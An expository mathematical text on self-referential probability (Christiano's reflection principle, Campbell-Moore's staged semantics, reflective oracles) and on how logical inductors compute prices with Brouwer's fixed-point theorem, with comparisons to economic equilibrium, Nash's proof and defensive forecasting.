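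A partial converse follows. If P assigns positive probability to a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in an open interval disjoint from [a, b], and P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜φ⌝) lying in that interval.

### The existence proof

Let A be the set of coherent valuations that assign 1 to every axiom of T. Since T is consistent, there is a world in which all its axioms are true. The valuation that assigns 1 to the sentences true in that world and 0 to the others belongs to A, so A is non-empty. A valuation P belongs to A exactly when it satisfies certain equations, each involving at most three values of P. Averages and limits of valuations that satisfy these equations also satisfy them, so A is convex and closed in the product topology. A is also compact in this topology, because it is a closed subset of an infinite product of closed, bounded intervals.

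For each P in A, let F(P) be the set of all Q in A such that Q(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. If P is in F(P), then P assigns probability 1 to every true statement that one of its own values lies in a given open interval, which is the reflection principle. It remains to check the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

F(P) is convex, because if two valuations both assign 1 to a sentence, so does any average of them. It is also non-empty. Any finite set of the required interval statements concerns finitely many sentences φ, and for each of these we can choose a rational number that lies in all of its intervals. Since T places no restriction on Pr, we can let Pr take the chosen values, so the finite set is consistent with T. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the statements, so all of them together are consistent with T. Some world therefore makes them all true,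 and its valuation is in F(P).

To show that F has a closed graph, let Pₖ converge to P and Qₖ to Q, with Qₖ in F(Pₖ) for every k. Suppose that a < P(φ) < b. Because both inequalities are strict, Pₖ(φ) also lies between a and b for all large enough k. For those k, Qₖ assigns 1 to the sentence a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, so the limit Q does too. This holds for every φ, a and b, so Q is in F(P). By the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, F has a fixed point.

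The proof requires that T place no constraints on Pr. Set theory's axiom schemas generate an axiom for each formula, and in the draft they could not use formulas containing Pr. The discussion under Yudkowsky's post produced a way to allow such formulas.

### What paradoxical sentences get

Alice's situation corresponds to a sentence G with G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1/2, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1/2, so P(G) would be 0. Each case contradicts its assumption, so P(G) = 1/2. If the threshold is any rational p with 0 < p ≤ 1 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives P(G) = p.

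P must also assign 1/2 to the sentence Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1/2, because it is equivalent to G. Yet P is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) is within any given positive distance of 1/2. When the threshold is 30% instead, Yudkowsky describes P as believing that the sentence's probability has a 30% chance of being slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being slightly over. A commenter compared this with connecting the output of a NOT gate to its input. The commenter had expected the gate to switch back and forth, but the voltage settled between the levels for 0 and 1.

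Such sentences also imply that P gives every single world probability zero. Let H be any sentence with P(H) > 0, and let p be a rational number between one third and two thirds of P(H). By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K equivalent to "H, and Pr(⌜H ∧ K⌝) < p". The argument for G gives P(H ∧ K) = p, so K splits the worlds in which H is true into two parts, each with less than two thirds of the probability of H. We can repeat this on either part as often as we like, so the part containing any given world can be made to have arbitrarily small probability.

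### Why the inequalities must be strict

If the inequalities were non-strict, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b would imply P(a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) = 1. With a = b = 1/2, any valuation with P(G) = 1/2 would have to assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1/2. It would then assign probability 0 to G, which is a contradiction. Values of P(G) above and below 1/2 lead to contradictions as before, so no valuation satisfies this version.

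The proof fails because the graph of F is no longer closed. Let Pₖ(φ) = 1/2 + 1/(k + 2), which converges to P(φ) = 1/2. Each Qₖ in F(Pₖ) must be certain that Pr(⌜φ⌝) equals 1/2 + 1/(k + 2), so it gives probability 0 to the sentence Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1/2. The limit Q also gives this sentence probability 0, but F(P) now contains only valuations that give it probability 1, so Q is not in F(P). The other conditions of Kakutani's theorem still hold.

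Making the principle an equivalence also fails, even with strict inequalities. Let E be a sentence with E ↔ Pr(⌜E⌝) < 1. The one-way principle gives P(E) = 1, so P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜E⌝) < 1. The reverse implication would then give P(E) < 1, contradicting P(E) = 1. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post were disappointed that the implication runs only one way. One reply was that programmers already avoid exact comparisons of decimal numbers because rounding makes them unreliable.

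### Infinitely many statements at once

In the one-way version, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜E⌝) < 1" and, for each positive integer n, to "Pr(⌜E⌝) > 1 − 1/n". So P assigns probability 0 to each statement "Pr(⌜E⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n", but probability 1 to "there is an n with Pr(⌜E⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n", which follows in T from Pr(⌜E⌝) < 1.

Campbell-Moore (2015) uses this example in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* and credits the observation to Hannes Leitgeb. P violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. The sentences to which P assigns probability 1 are also ω-inconsistent: they include the claim that some number has a property and, for each particular number, the claim that it does not. They are still consistent in ordinary logic, because a world may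 contain "non-standard" numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2, …. In the worlds to which P gives weight, Pr(⌜E⌝) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every 1/n.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggested interpreting Pr as an endless sequence of better and better approximations that the reasoner computes to its probabilities, and P as the limit of that sequence. For example, the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … stays below 1 at every stage although its limit is 1. This interpretation makes the infinitesimals less strange, but P is still wrong about the natural numbers.

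The error can affect decisions that involve an unlimited future. In the procrastination paradox, each agent in an endless sequence can press a button or leave it to a later agent, and wants only for somebody to press it eventually. If each agent reasons that a later one will press it, nobody ever does. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, both Christiano's logic and reflective oracles allow this failure. One proposed remedy is to allow only goals for which sufficiently late actions matter very little.

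P also cannot be certain of the reflection principle as a general law, although each of its instances holds. P is certain that Pr(⌜E⌝) < 1. If it were also certain of the general law, it would be certain that the sentence "Pr(⌜E⌝) < 1" has probability 1 under Pr. That sentence is equivalent to E, so if P is certain that Pr assigns equivalent sentences the same probability, it would also be certain that Pr(⌜E⌝) = 1, which is a contradiction. In their paper's conclusion, Christiano and colleagues attribute Tarski's result, in a sense, to the infinite precision that complete certainty requires. That is fair for any one sentence, but some of the difficulty returns for statements about all numbers or all sentences.

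### No method for computing the assignment

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the proof shows that P exists without showing how to compute it. No program can compute a suitable P. Such a P assigns 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes, and if T includes Peano arithmetic, no program that always gives an answer can separate these two sets, even by just giving theorems values above 1/2 and refutable sentences values below it. The uncomputability comes from coherence, not self-reference, since a coherent valuation without the symbol Pr is uncomputable for the same reason.

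### Truth values in stages

Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper avoids the failure with infinitely many statements by adapting Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which assigns truth values to sentences in stages. "0 = 0" becomes true first, then "'0 = 0' is true", and so on. The liar sentence L never receives a value.

For probability, Campbell-Moore starts from a set of possible situations and, for each situation, a probability distribution over all of them. Suppose φ is already true in situations with total probability 1/3, already false in situations with total probability 1/3, and undecided in the rest. The next stage makes "φ has probability at least 0.3" true and "φ has probability at least 0.7" false, since neither result depends on how the undecided cases turn out. It leaves "φ has probability at least 0.5" undecided. Later stages add truth values but never withdraw any, so the process reaches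 a stage, possibly after infinitely many steps, where nothing more changes. That stage is a fixed point of the evaluation procedure, and its existence requires neither continuity nor convexity.

If the process starts with no values at all, the sentence about Alice's promotion stays undecided, and its probability is the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas Christiano and colleagues give it exactly 1/2. "L or not L" also has a lower bound of 0, although it is a tautology, so the ranges do not obey the usual laws of probability. But the upper and lower bounds satisfy the Gaifman condition whenever the underlying distributions are countably additive. Campbell-Moore's semantics is therefore safer for a reasoner that must reason correctly about all natural numbers, though a range from 0 to 1 is little help to one that must bet on every sentence.

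Campbell-Moore's 2016 thesis also develops a "revision" theory, which keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities. It yields an endless sequence of interpretations of the probability symbol, and it is hard to single out one as correct.

### From truth predicates to oracles

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post showed that the reflection principle is too weak to guide some simple choices. Let G now be equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B pays 5. Suppose the agent judges A by the probability of G given that it chooses A. If P gives choosing A probability 0, Pr can still give it an infinitesimal probability, and the reflection principle does not determine how that probability is divided between G and not-G. If more than half goes to G, A appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent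 takes B, and its belief that it would not choose A is correct.

Another commenter proposed that agents compute the expected payoff of each option without conditioning on having chosen it. Several such agents in a game would play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player gains by changing only their own.

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) constructs a predicate suited to such agents. It takes two sentences φ and ψ that cannot both be true, and its value is 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is. An agent choosing between two actions lets φ be the statement that the first has strictly higher expected utility, and ψ the statement that the second does. It then takes the second action with probability equal to the predicate's value. If the actions have equal expected utility, every probability is equally good.

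Both sentences must be "open", meaning that if one is true for certain values of the predicate, it stays true when those values change slightly. Strict inequalities between continuous quantities are open, but equations generally are not. Openness serves the same purpose here as the strict inequalities in the 2013 proof. If ψ is true in the limit, it is already true from some point in the sequence onward, so the predicate's values there are all 1 and their limit is 1.

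Fallenstein's proof used advanced set theory, including the assumption that an inaccessible cardinal exists, which the standard axioms cannot prove. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Christiano worried that few people could follow it in this form and suggested replacing sentences with programs. Christiano had discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. The proposed oracle takes a program M, which can flip coins and call the oracle, and a whole number n. It returns a number, possibly at random, within 1/n of a certain interval. The interval runs from the probability that M outputs 1 to one minus the probability that M outputs 0. Its width is the probability that M runs forever, so it is a single point if M always outputs 0 or 1.

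Fallenstein simplified this to the yes-or-no question about a threshold p used in the reflective oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues published in 2015. Programs need no separate condition like openness. In any finite number of steps, a program can call the oracle only finitely many times, so the probability that it has output 1 by then varies continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities.

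## How a logical inductor sets its prices with Brouwer's theorem

The valuation that Christiano and colleagues proved to exist covers infinitely many sentences, and no program can compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor is computable. Each day it gives non-zero prices to only finitely many sentences, so Brouwer's theorem in finitely many dimensions is enough. The prices can be wrong or inconsistent on any given day and become coherent only in the limit.

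### Shares and trades

Each day, the market sets prices between 0 and 1 for shares that are worth $1 if their sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A trading strategy for day n turns the prices into an order, which lists how many shares to buy of each of finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. We write T[φ] for the number of shares of φ in the order. This number may depend on the prices of day n and all earlier days, but only through a formula built from prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), which allows division but never by zero. All such formulas are continuous, and if the prices are rational, a computer can evaluate them exactly.

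The trader buys and sells at the market price. For example, buying 3 shares of φ at $0.40 and selling 2 shares of ψ at $0.30 costs $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60. The strategy includes this payment as a cash term of −0.60. The trade is then worth $2.40 if only φ is true, $0.40 if both sentences are true, −$0.60 if neither is, and −$2.60 if only ψ is. In general, a trade T at prices V has the following worth in a world W:

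W(T) = the sum, over all sentences φ in the order, of T[φ] · (W(φ) − V(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. Putting the price V(φ) in place of W(φ) makes every term zero, so a trade is always worth exactly nothing when valued at the current prices.

Unlike the worlds in the previous section, these assignments may be inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues allow this because a reasoner with limited time cannot tell immediately which ones are consistent.

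### When a trader exploits the market

A deductive process proves theorems over time. Let Dₙ be the finite set of sentences it has proved by day n, for instance all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it and it follows the usual truth rules for "and", "or" and "not". As the process proves more sentences, fewer worlds remain plausible.

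A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. For each day n, we add up its trades from day 1 to day n and compute what they are worth in each world that is plausible on day n. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is $0.50 every day, a trader buys one share daily, and the process proves the sentence on day t. Before day t, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost $0.50 per day. From day t on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net gain by day n is $0.50 × n in all of them. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $0.50 × (t − 1) and its gains grow without bound.

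*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a forum post, describes the shares more simply, as assets that pay out once someone proves or refutes the sentence. But the theory leaves some sentences undecided, and their shares never pay out. The definition by plausible worlds covers these shares too. If a trader buys a share of an undecidable sentence every day at $0.50, its net gain by day n is $0.50 × n in some plausible worlds and −$0.50 × n in others. The trader is not exploiting the market, because its possible losses have no bound. If φ and ψ are both undecidable but "φ or ψ" is a theorem, a trader can buy 10 shares of φ at $0.20 and 10 of ψ at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this purchase indefinitely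 and exploit the market without ever holding a share that pays out.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using such prices in games between programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate has no measure of how likely that is until it finds a proof. The price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates" would give it a degree of confidence before then.

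### The Fixed Point Lemma

To find prices that hold up against the trades they cause, we start with a single trader on a single day. The earlier prices can no longer change, so the order T depends only on today's prices V. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that takes V to new prices:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

The map raises the price of each sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of each sentence it sells. The maximum and minimum keep the result between 0 and 1. The formula adds a number of shares to a price, which Garrabrant and colleagues call odd, but the fixed points depend only on whether the trader buys or sells. Adding half or double the number of shares would give a different map with the same fixed points.

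Brouwer's theorem applies to this map. If the order involves k sentences, we set the price of every other sentence to 0, and the k remaining prices form a point of the cube [0, 1]ᵏ, which is non-empty, compact and convex. The map is continuous because the trading strategy is continuous. It takes the cube to itself because the maximum and minimum keep each price between 0 and 1. Without them, a trader that always buys one share would give the map x + 1, which has no fixed point.

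The Fixed Point Lemma states that for every trading strategy there are prices V at which the trade is worth at most 0 in every world. To prove it, let V be a fixed point of the map, so that for each φ in the order

V(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T[φ])).

- If the trader buys φ, then V(φ) + T[φ] is greater than V(φ). The two sides can be equal only if the limit of 1 applies, so V(φ) = 1. The trader pays $1 for a share that is worth at most $1.
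- If the trader sells φ, the limit of 0 applies in the same way, so V(φ) = 0. The trader gives away a share that is worth at least nothing.
- If T[φ] = 0, the sentence contributes nothing.

So T[φ] · (W(φ) − V(φ)) is at most 0 for every φ and every world W, and therefore the sum is too.

The converse also holds: if a trade is worth at most 0 in every world, the prices are a fixed point. Since every combination of truth values counts as a world, there is a world in which every sentence the trader buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. The trade's worth in that world is

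(1 − V(φ)) · T[φ] for each φ bought, plus V(φ) · |T[φ]| for each φ sold.

None of these terms is negative, so the total is at most 0 only if each term is 0. This requires a price of 1 for every sentence bought and 0 for every sentence sold.

### Two sentences with numbers

Let the order contain two sentences, ψ and φ, with

T[ψ] = 0.7 − V(ψ) and T[φ] = V(ψ) − V(φ) + 0.2.

The trader buys ψ when its price is below 0.7 and sells it when its price is above 0.7. It buys φ when its price is below the price of ψ plus 0.2, and sells it when its price is above that. If both prices are 0.5, the trader buys 0.2 shares of each, so the map raises both prices to 0.7. At these prices it no longer trades ψ but still buys 0.2 shares of φ, so the map raises the price of φ to 0.9. The trader then makes no trades, so prices of 0.7 for ψ and 0.9 for φ are a fixed point. There is no other fixed point, because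 the map always takes V(ψ) to 0.7 and V(φ) to V(ψ) + 0.2, limited to at most 1.

With 0.5 in place of 0.2, the price of ψ is still 0.7. The trader would stop buying φ only at a price of 1.2, but prices can't exceed 1, so the map cuts the price to 1. At that price the trader still buys 0.7 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.2 shares of φ, for $0.20. The shares are worth $0.20 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so the trader either breaks even or loses $0.20.

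In both examples, applying the map repeatedly leads to the fixed point, but this doesn't always work. If a trader buys 1 − 2V(φ) shares of a single sentence φ, the map takes V(φ) to 1 − V(φ). From any starting price other than 0.5, the result then alternates forever between two values, as it did for the forecaster who used trial and error.

### MarketMaker

MarketMaker, the part of the algorithm that sets prices, goes through a list of all possible rational prices for the sentences being traded, rather than applying the map repeatedly. It stops at the first prices for which the trade is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world.

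MarketMaker allows this small gain because a fixed point can have irrational coordinates, which a program cannot write down as fractions. If a trader buys 1/2 − V(φ)² shares of φ, the only fixed point is V(φ) = √(1/2) = 0.70710…. At a price of 0.7, the trader buys 0.01 shares and gains 0.01 × 0.3 = $0.003 if φ is true. This is below 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039, so 0.7 is accurate enough on any of the first eight days. At 0.707, the gain is about $0.00004, which is small enough through day 14.

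Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search ends. There are uncountably many worlds, but the worth of an order for k sentences depends only on the truth values of those sentences, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases to consider. In each case the worth varies continuously with the prices, and because there are finitely many cases, the largest worth does too. At the fixed point the largest worth is at most 0, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ for all prices close enough to the fixed point. Some of these prices are rational, so the list contains suitable prices. The program can evaluate the order exactly at rational prices, so it can check whether each entry in the list is suitable. The lemma gives no estimate of how long the search takes.

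If MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, then in every world the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 2⁻ⁿ dollars by day n, which is less than $1. Because its worth is bounded above, the trader does not exploit the market. This holds for any deductive process, because the bound applies to all worlds, plausible or not.

### Combining all traders into one

The criterion requires that none of the infinitely many efficient traders can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues combine these traders into one, called TradingFirm, and let MarketMaker set prices against it, so MarketMaker has to find only one approximate fixed point a day.

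The algorithm first lists all efficient traders. To do this, it lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial f. For each pair, it runs the program on input n for up to f(n) steps. If the program produces a valid strategy for day n in that time, the trader uses it, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every pair gives an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears in the list. The algorithm needs the time limit because no general method can decide whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so it can't find the efficient traders by checking programs one by one.

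Garrabrant and colleagues limit each trader's losses with a procedure called Budgeter before adding up the traders' orders. Without Budgeter, one trader could gain $1 a day while another lost $1 a day. Their total would always be zero, so MarketMaker's limit on the total would not stop the first trader from gaining forever.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down any order that could lose more than what remains of the budget in some plausible world. Suppose b = 1, the trader's holdings are worth −$0.40 in a plausible world, and today's order would lose another $0.80 there. Only $0.60 of the budget is left in that world, so Budgeter multiplies the whole order by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If several plausible worlds require a reduction, it uses the smallest factor. The factor is a continuous function of today's prices, so the result is still a valid trading strategy. If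 the original trader's holdings were worth −b or less in a plausible world on any earlier day, Budgeter places no more orders. Whether it has stopped depends only on past prices, so today's strategy is still continuous in today's prices.

A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves all its orders unchanged. But one generally cannot tell in advance how large that budget must be. Suppose a trader spends $0.50 a day on "1 + 1 = 2", and the proof appears on day 5. By day 4 the trader has lost $2 in the worlds where the sentence is false. Budgeter stops it after two days if its budget is $1. If its budget is $3, it is still trading on day 5, when those worlds are no longer plausible, and from then on it can buy without limit.

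TradingFirm therefore includes each trader k with every whole-number budget b, and multiplies its orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The version with budget b can lose at most b dollars, or b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ after the multiplication. Over all k and b, these losses add up to at most $2. If any one version gains without limit, TradingFirm does too, because the others can lose at most $2 in total. So TradingFirm exploits the market if any efficient trader does.

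TradingFirm's order each day must be finite, or MarketMaker could not process it. Trader k therefore starts trading only on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. Missing the earlier days can't prevent a trader from exploiting the market later. TradingFirm still runs each active trader with infinitely many budgets, but a program can calculate a limit on how much the trader could have lost by day n, whatever the prices. All budgets above that limit give the same order, so TradingFirm can count that order once, using the sum of their weights.

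On each day n of the complete algorithm, TradingFirm computes its strategy from the prices of days 1 to n − 1, and MarketMaker then finds prices for day n against that strategy. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1 in every world, so neither TradingFirm nor, therefore, any efficient trader exploits the market.

The same figures limit what each trader can gain. Version b of trader k contributes 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times its worth to TradingFirm, the other versions and traders together contribute at least −$2, and the total is below $1, so version b is worth less than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. The limit is very large for traders far down the list, but the criterion requires only that some limit exist.

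### How the market clears

A market clears when supply equals demand. At an exact fixed point, the market clears for every sentence priced strictly between 0 and 1, because TradingFirm's order for that sentence is zero and the traders' weighted purchases therefore match their weighted sales. At a price of 1, traders may buy more shares than they sell, and MarketMaker supplies the rest. It cannot lose money on these shares, since it receives $1 for each and owes at most $1. At a price of 0, it can take any surplus shares for free. With rational prices near the fixed point, supply and demand match only approximately.

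*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) uses a similar condition for markets in ordinary goods. In its equilibrium, demand doesn't exceed supply for any good, and supply exceeds demand only for goods with a price of zero, such as air. Shares in sentences also have a maximum price of $1, and demand can exceed supply at that price. The two cases are symmetric, because selling a share of φ for nothing has the same result as buying a share of "not φ" for $1.

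Debreu outlines a proof for goods in *Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*. An imaginary agency observes the excess demand at the current prices and picks new prices, adding up to 1, that maximize the value of this excess demand. It therefore gives positive prices only to the goods with the largest excess demand. If several goods tie, it can divide the total of 1 between them in any way, so the rule is a correspondence and the proof needs Kakutani's theorem. Applied to shares, the rule would set the price of every sentence the trader buys to 1 and of every sentence it sells to 0, and would allow any price for a sentence it does not trade. This correspondence has the same fixed points as the map in the lemma. Garrabrant and colleagues can use Brouwer's theorem because their map moves prices by the size of the order instead of setting them to 0 or 1.

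Debreu's proof also assumes Walras' law, by which the total value of excess demand is zero at the current prices. Trades in shares meet the same condition because the cash term makes each trade's total value zero at the current prices.

In game theory, John Nash made the same change from Kakutani's theorem to Brouwer's. He first used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, then replaced that proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) with one based on Brouwer's, calling the new proof a considerable improvement. It uses a map that adjusts each player's probabilities. For each pure strategy (a definite choice, such as heads), the map calculates how much more the player would earn by always making that choice, and adds any positive gain to the choice's probability. It then divides the player's probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

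Suppose that in Matching Pennies the winner receives 1 and the loser pays 1, the first player chooses heads with probability 0.5, and the second chooses heads with probability 0.8. The first player, who wins if the coins match, earns 0 on average but would earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by always choosing heads, a gain of 0.6. The map changes the first player's probability of heads to (0.5 + 0.6)/1.6, or about 0.69. At a fixed point, no choice has a positive gain. Each player gives positive probability to at least one choice that earns no more than the player's average, and the map adds nothing to that choice's probability. If another choice had a positive gain, the division that makes the probabilities sum to 1 would lower the first choice's probability, so the point would not be fixed.

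Nash's map and the one in the Fixed Point Lemma both add a correction and then bring the result back into the allowed set. Nash's map divides, while the lemma's cuts values off at 0 and 1. Nash's players seek higher payoffs, and Arrow and Debreu derive demand from consumers who maximise utility and firms that maximise profit, which requires assumptions about preferences, production and initial property. But a trader in a logical inductor can follow any continuous rule, including one that loses money every day.

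### What the traders contribute

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist each day, but they need not be sensible. If the only trader always buys 0.3 − V shares of "1 + 1 = 2", where V is the price, then the price is 0.3 forever. The trader buys no shares at that price, so it gains nothing, which satisfies the condition in the Fixed Point Lemma. A sentence that appears in no order has price 0 even if it is a theorem. Neither the lemma nor MarketMaker uses the deductive process. Proved theorems affect prices only through the traders, whose strategies can depend on them, and through Budgeter, which checks losses in plausible worlds.

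Suppose the process has already proved "1 + 1 = 2", and add a second trader that buys 1 − V shares. Give both traders the same weight and a budget of $1. Their combined order is 1.3 − 2V, so the price is 0.65. At this price, the first trader sells the second 0.35 shares a day. Each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the first trader loses 0.35 × 0.35 = $0.1225 a day and the second gains as much. After eight days the first trader has lost $0.98, so on the ninth day Budgeter limits its loss to the remaining $0.02, and the price rises to about 0.86. From the tenth day on, the first trader no longer trades and the price is 1. In the full algorithm, versions of the first trader with larger budgets last longer but have less weight.

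A trader can improve the prices without any information about whether a sentence is true. If the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to $0.90, a trader that buys one share of each gains $0.10, because exactly one of them is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader would exploit the market if it could keep doing this, so in a logical inductor the two prices must eventually add up to nearly $1. Similarly, a trader that buys φ when its price is low and sells it when its price is high would exploit the market if the price fluctuated forever, so every price converges.

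Traders can also make the market anticipate proofs. Suppose an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each easy to write down but very slow to prove. A trader can buy a share of φₙ when its price on day n is below 0.99, wait for the proof, however long it takes, and then look for the next cheap theorem in the sequence. It never has more than $1 at risk and gains at least $0.01 each time. If such low prices occurred infinitely often, it would exploit the market. The same holds for any threshold below 1, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ appears only much later. (The full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with continuous ones, as the rules for traders require.)

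These arguments use only the criterion, so they apply to every logical inductor, however it finds its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have, all of which logical inductors have. Logical inductors are designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow.

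Forecasting theorists had already used a fixed-point argument to choose forecasts against a set of bettors. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2005), Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues study a game in which a bettor called Skeptic announces a continuous betting rule S, a forecaster announces a forecast f, and then the outcome y is revealed. The forecaster can always choose f so that the bettor's gain, S(f) · (y − f), is at most 0 for every possible y. If f is a list of prices and y a list of truth values, this result is the Fixed Point Lemma, which appeared in logical induction eleven years later. They prove it with Schauder and Tychonoff's extension of Brouwer's theorem, because their forecasts may have infinitely many coordinates. For a single yes-or-no outcome, which *Defensive forecasting* covers, the intermediate value theorem is enough. *Continuous and randomized defensive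 forecasting* (2007) uses a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz about closed sets in a simplex, a close relative of Sperner's lemma.

Vovk and colleagues use the result to turn laws of probability into forecasting methods. Many such laws have a betting rule that makes Skeptic rich if the forecasts violate the law. A forecaster who never lets that rule make money therefore produces forecasts that obey the law. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) connects this work with logical induction, with the market as a forecaster and the traders as gamblers. It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, some forecaster prevents every gambler with a finite budget from making an infinite profit.

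In the game that Vovk and colleagues study, the outcome arrives at the end of each round and settles all bets. In logical induction, a proof may take arbitrarily long or never arrive, so the inductor has to value unsettled bets. It uses their worth in every world that the theorems proved so far allow.

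## Why traders must be continuous, and what happens to paradoxical sentences

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the day's prices exist only because every trader's order varies continuously with those prices. A single trader whose order jumps as prices change can stop the algorithm.

### A trader with a jump

Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence φ if its price v is below 1/2, and sells one share if v is 1/2 or more.

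- If v is below 1/2, the trader gains 1 − v in a world where φ is true, which is more than 1/2.
- If v is 1/2 or more, the trader gains v in a world where φ is false, which is at least 1/2.

So at every price, the trade is worth at least 1/2 in some world. On day n, MarketMaker searches for a price at which the trade is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. On day 1 the limit is 1/2, which a price of exactly 1/2 meets. On day 2 the limit is 1/4, which no price meets, so the search never ends.

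A steep ramp can replace the jump. The trader then buys a full share at prices up to 0.49, sells a full share at 0.51 and above, and in between buys 100 × (1/2 − v) shares at price v, where a negative amount is a sale. At 1/2 it doesn't trade, so it gains nothing in any world. Nearby prices are also acceptable on early days. At 0.499 the trader buys 0.1 shares and gains about $0.05 if φ is true, which is within MarketMaker's limit through day 4. A steeper ramp narrows the band of acceptable prices, but the band disappears only when the ramp becomes vertical.

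One could also keep the jump and let the order at a price of exactly 1/2 be anything from buying one share to selling one. The order is then a correspondence, and Kakutani's theorem applies. The existence proof for reflective oracles uses this approach.

### Sentences about their own price

With an ordinary sentence, the trader with the jump may gain or lose, depending on whether φ is true. With some sentences it is certain to gain. Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. A program computes the prices, so arithmetic can express the property "the price of this sentence on day n is below p", and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ with

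χₙ ↔ (the price of χₙ on day n is below p).

Garrabrant and colleagues use the case p = 1/2 to explain why they exclude traders whose trades jump as prices change. If the price of χₙ is below 1/2, χₙ is true and the trader buys it. Otherwise χₙ is false and the trader sells it. Either way, the trader gains at least $0.50 once the deductive process settles χₙ. If it waits for each sentence to be settled before trading the next, it never risks more than $0.50 at a time, and its gains grow without bound. This works against any computable prices, so no computable market could meet the logical induction criterion if the criterion counted such traders.

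Continuous traders cannot do this. The price of χₙ on day n converges to p in every logical inductor, by Garrabrant and colleagues' Paradox Resistance theorem.

Two traders whose orders vary continuously with the price show why the price of χₙ converges to p. The first buys a full share of χₙ if the price is p − δ or less, nothing if it is p or more, and a fraction in between. It buys only when the price is below p, and χₙ is then true, so each share costs less than p and is eventually worth $1, a gain of more than 1 − p. The trader limits its unsettled purchases to one share, so it never risks more than p dollars. If the price of χₙ were below p − δ on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. The second trader does the reverse, selling only at prices above p, where χₙ is false. It would exploit the market if the price were above p + δ on infinitely many days. The price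 is therefore within δ of p from some day on. Since δ can be any positive number, the limit is p.

The ramps can also get steeper over time. A program can write down 2⁻ⁿ quickly, so a trader may use δ = 2⁻ⁿ on day n. The price of χₙ on day n is therefore within 2⁻ⁿ of p on all but finitely many days.

### True or false, but too close to tell

Each χₙ is either true or false. Its price on day n is a definite fraction, and anyone who runs the algorithm can compare it with p. The deductive process eventually proves or refutes χₙ, after which the price moves to 1 or 0. The theorem concerns only the price on day n.

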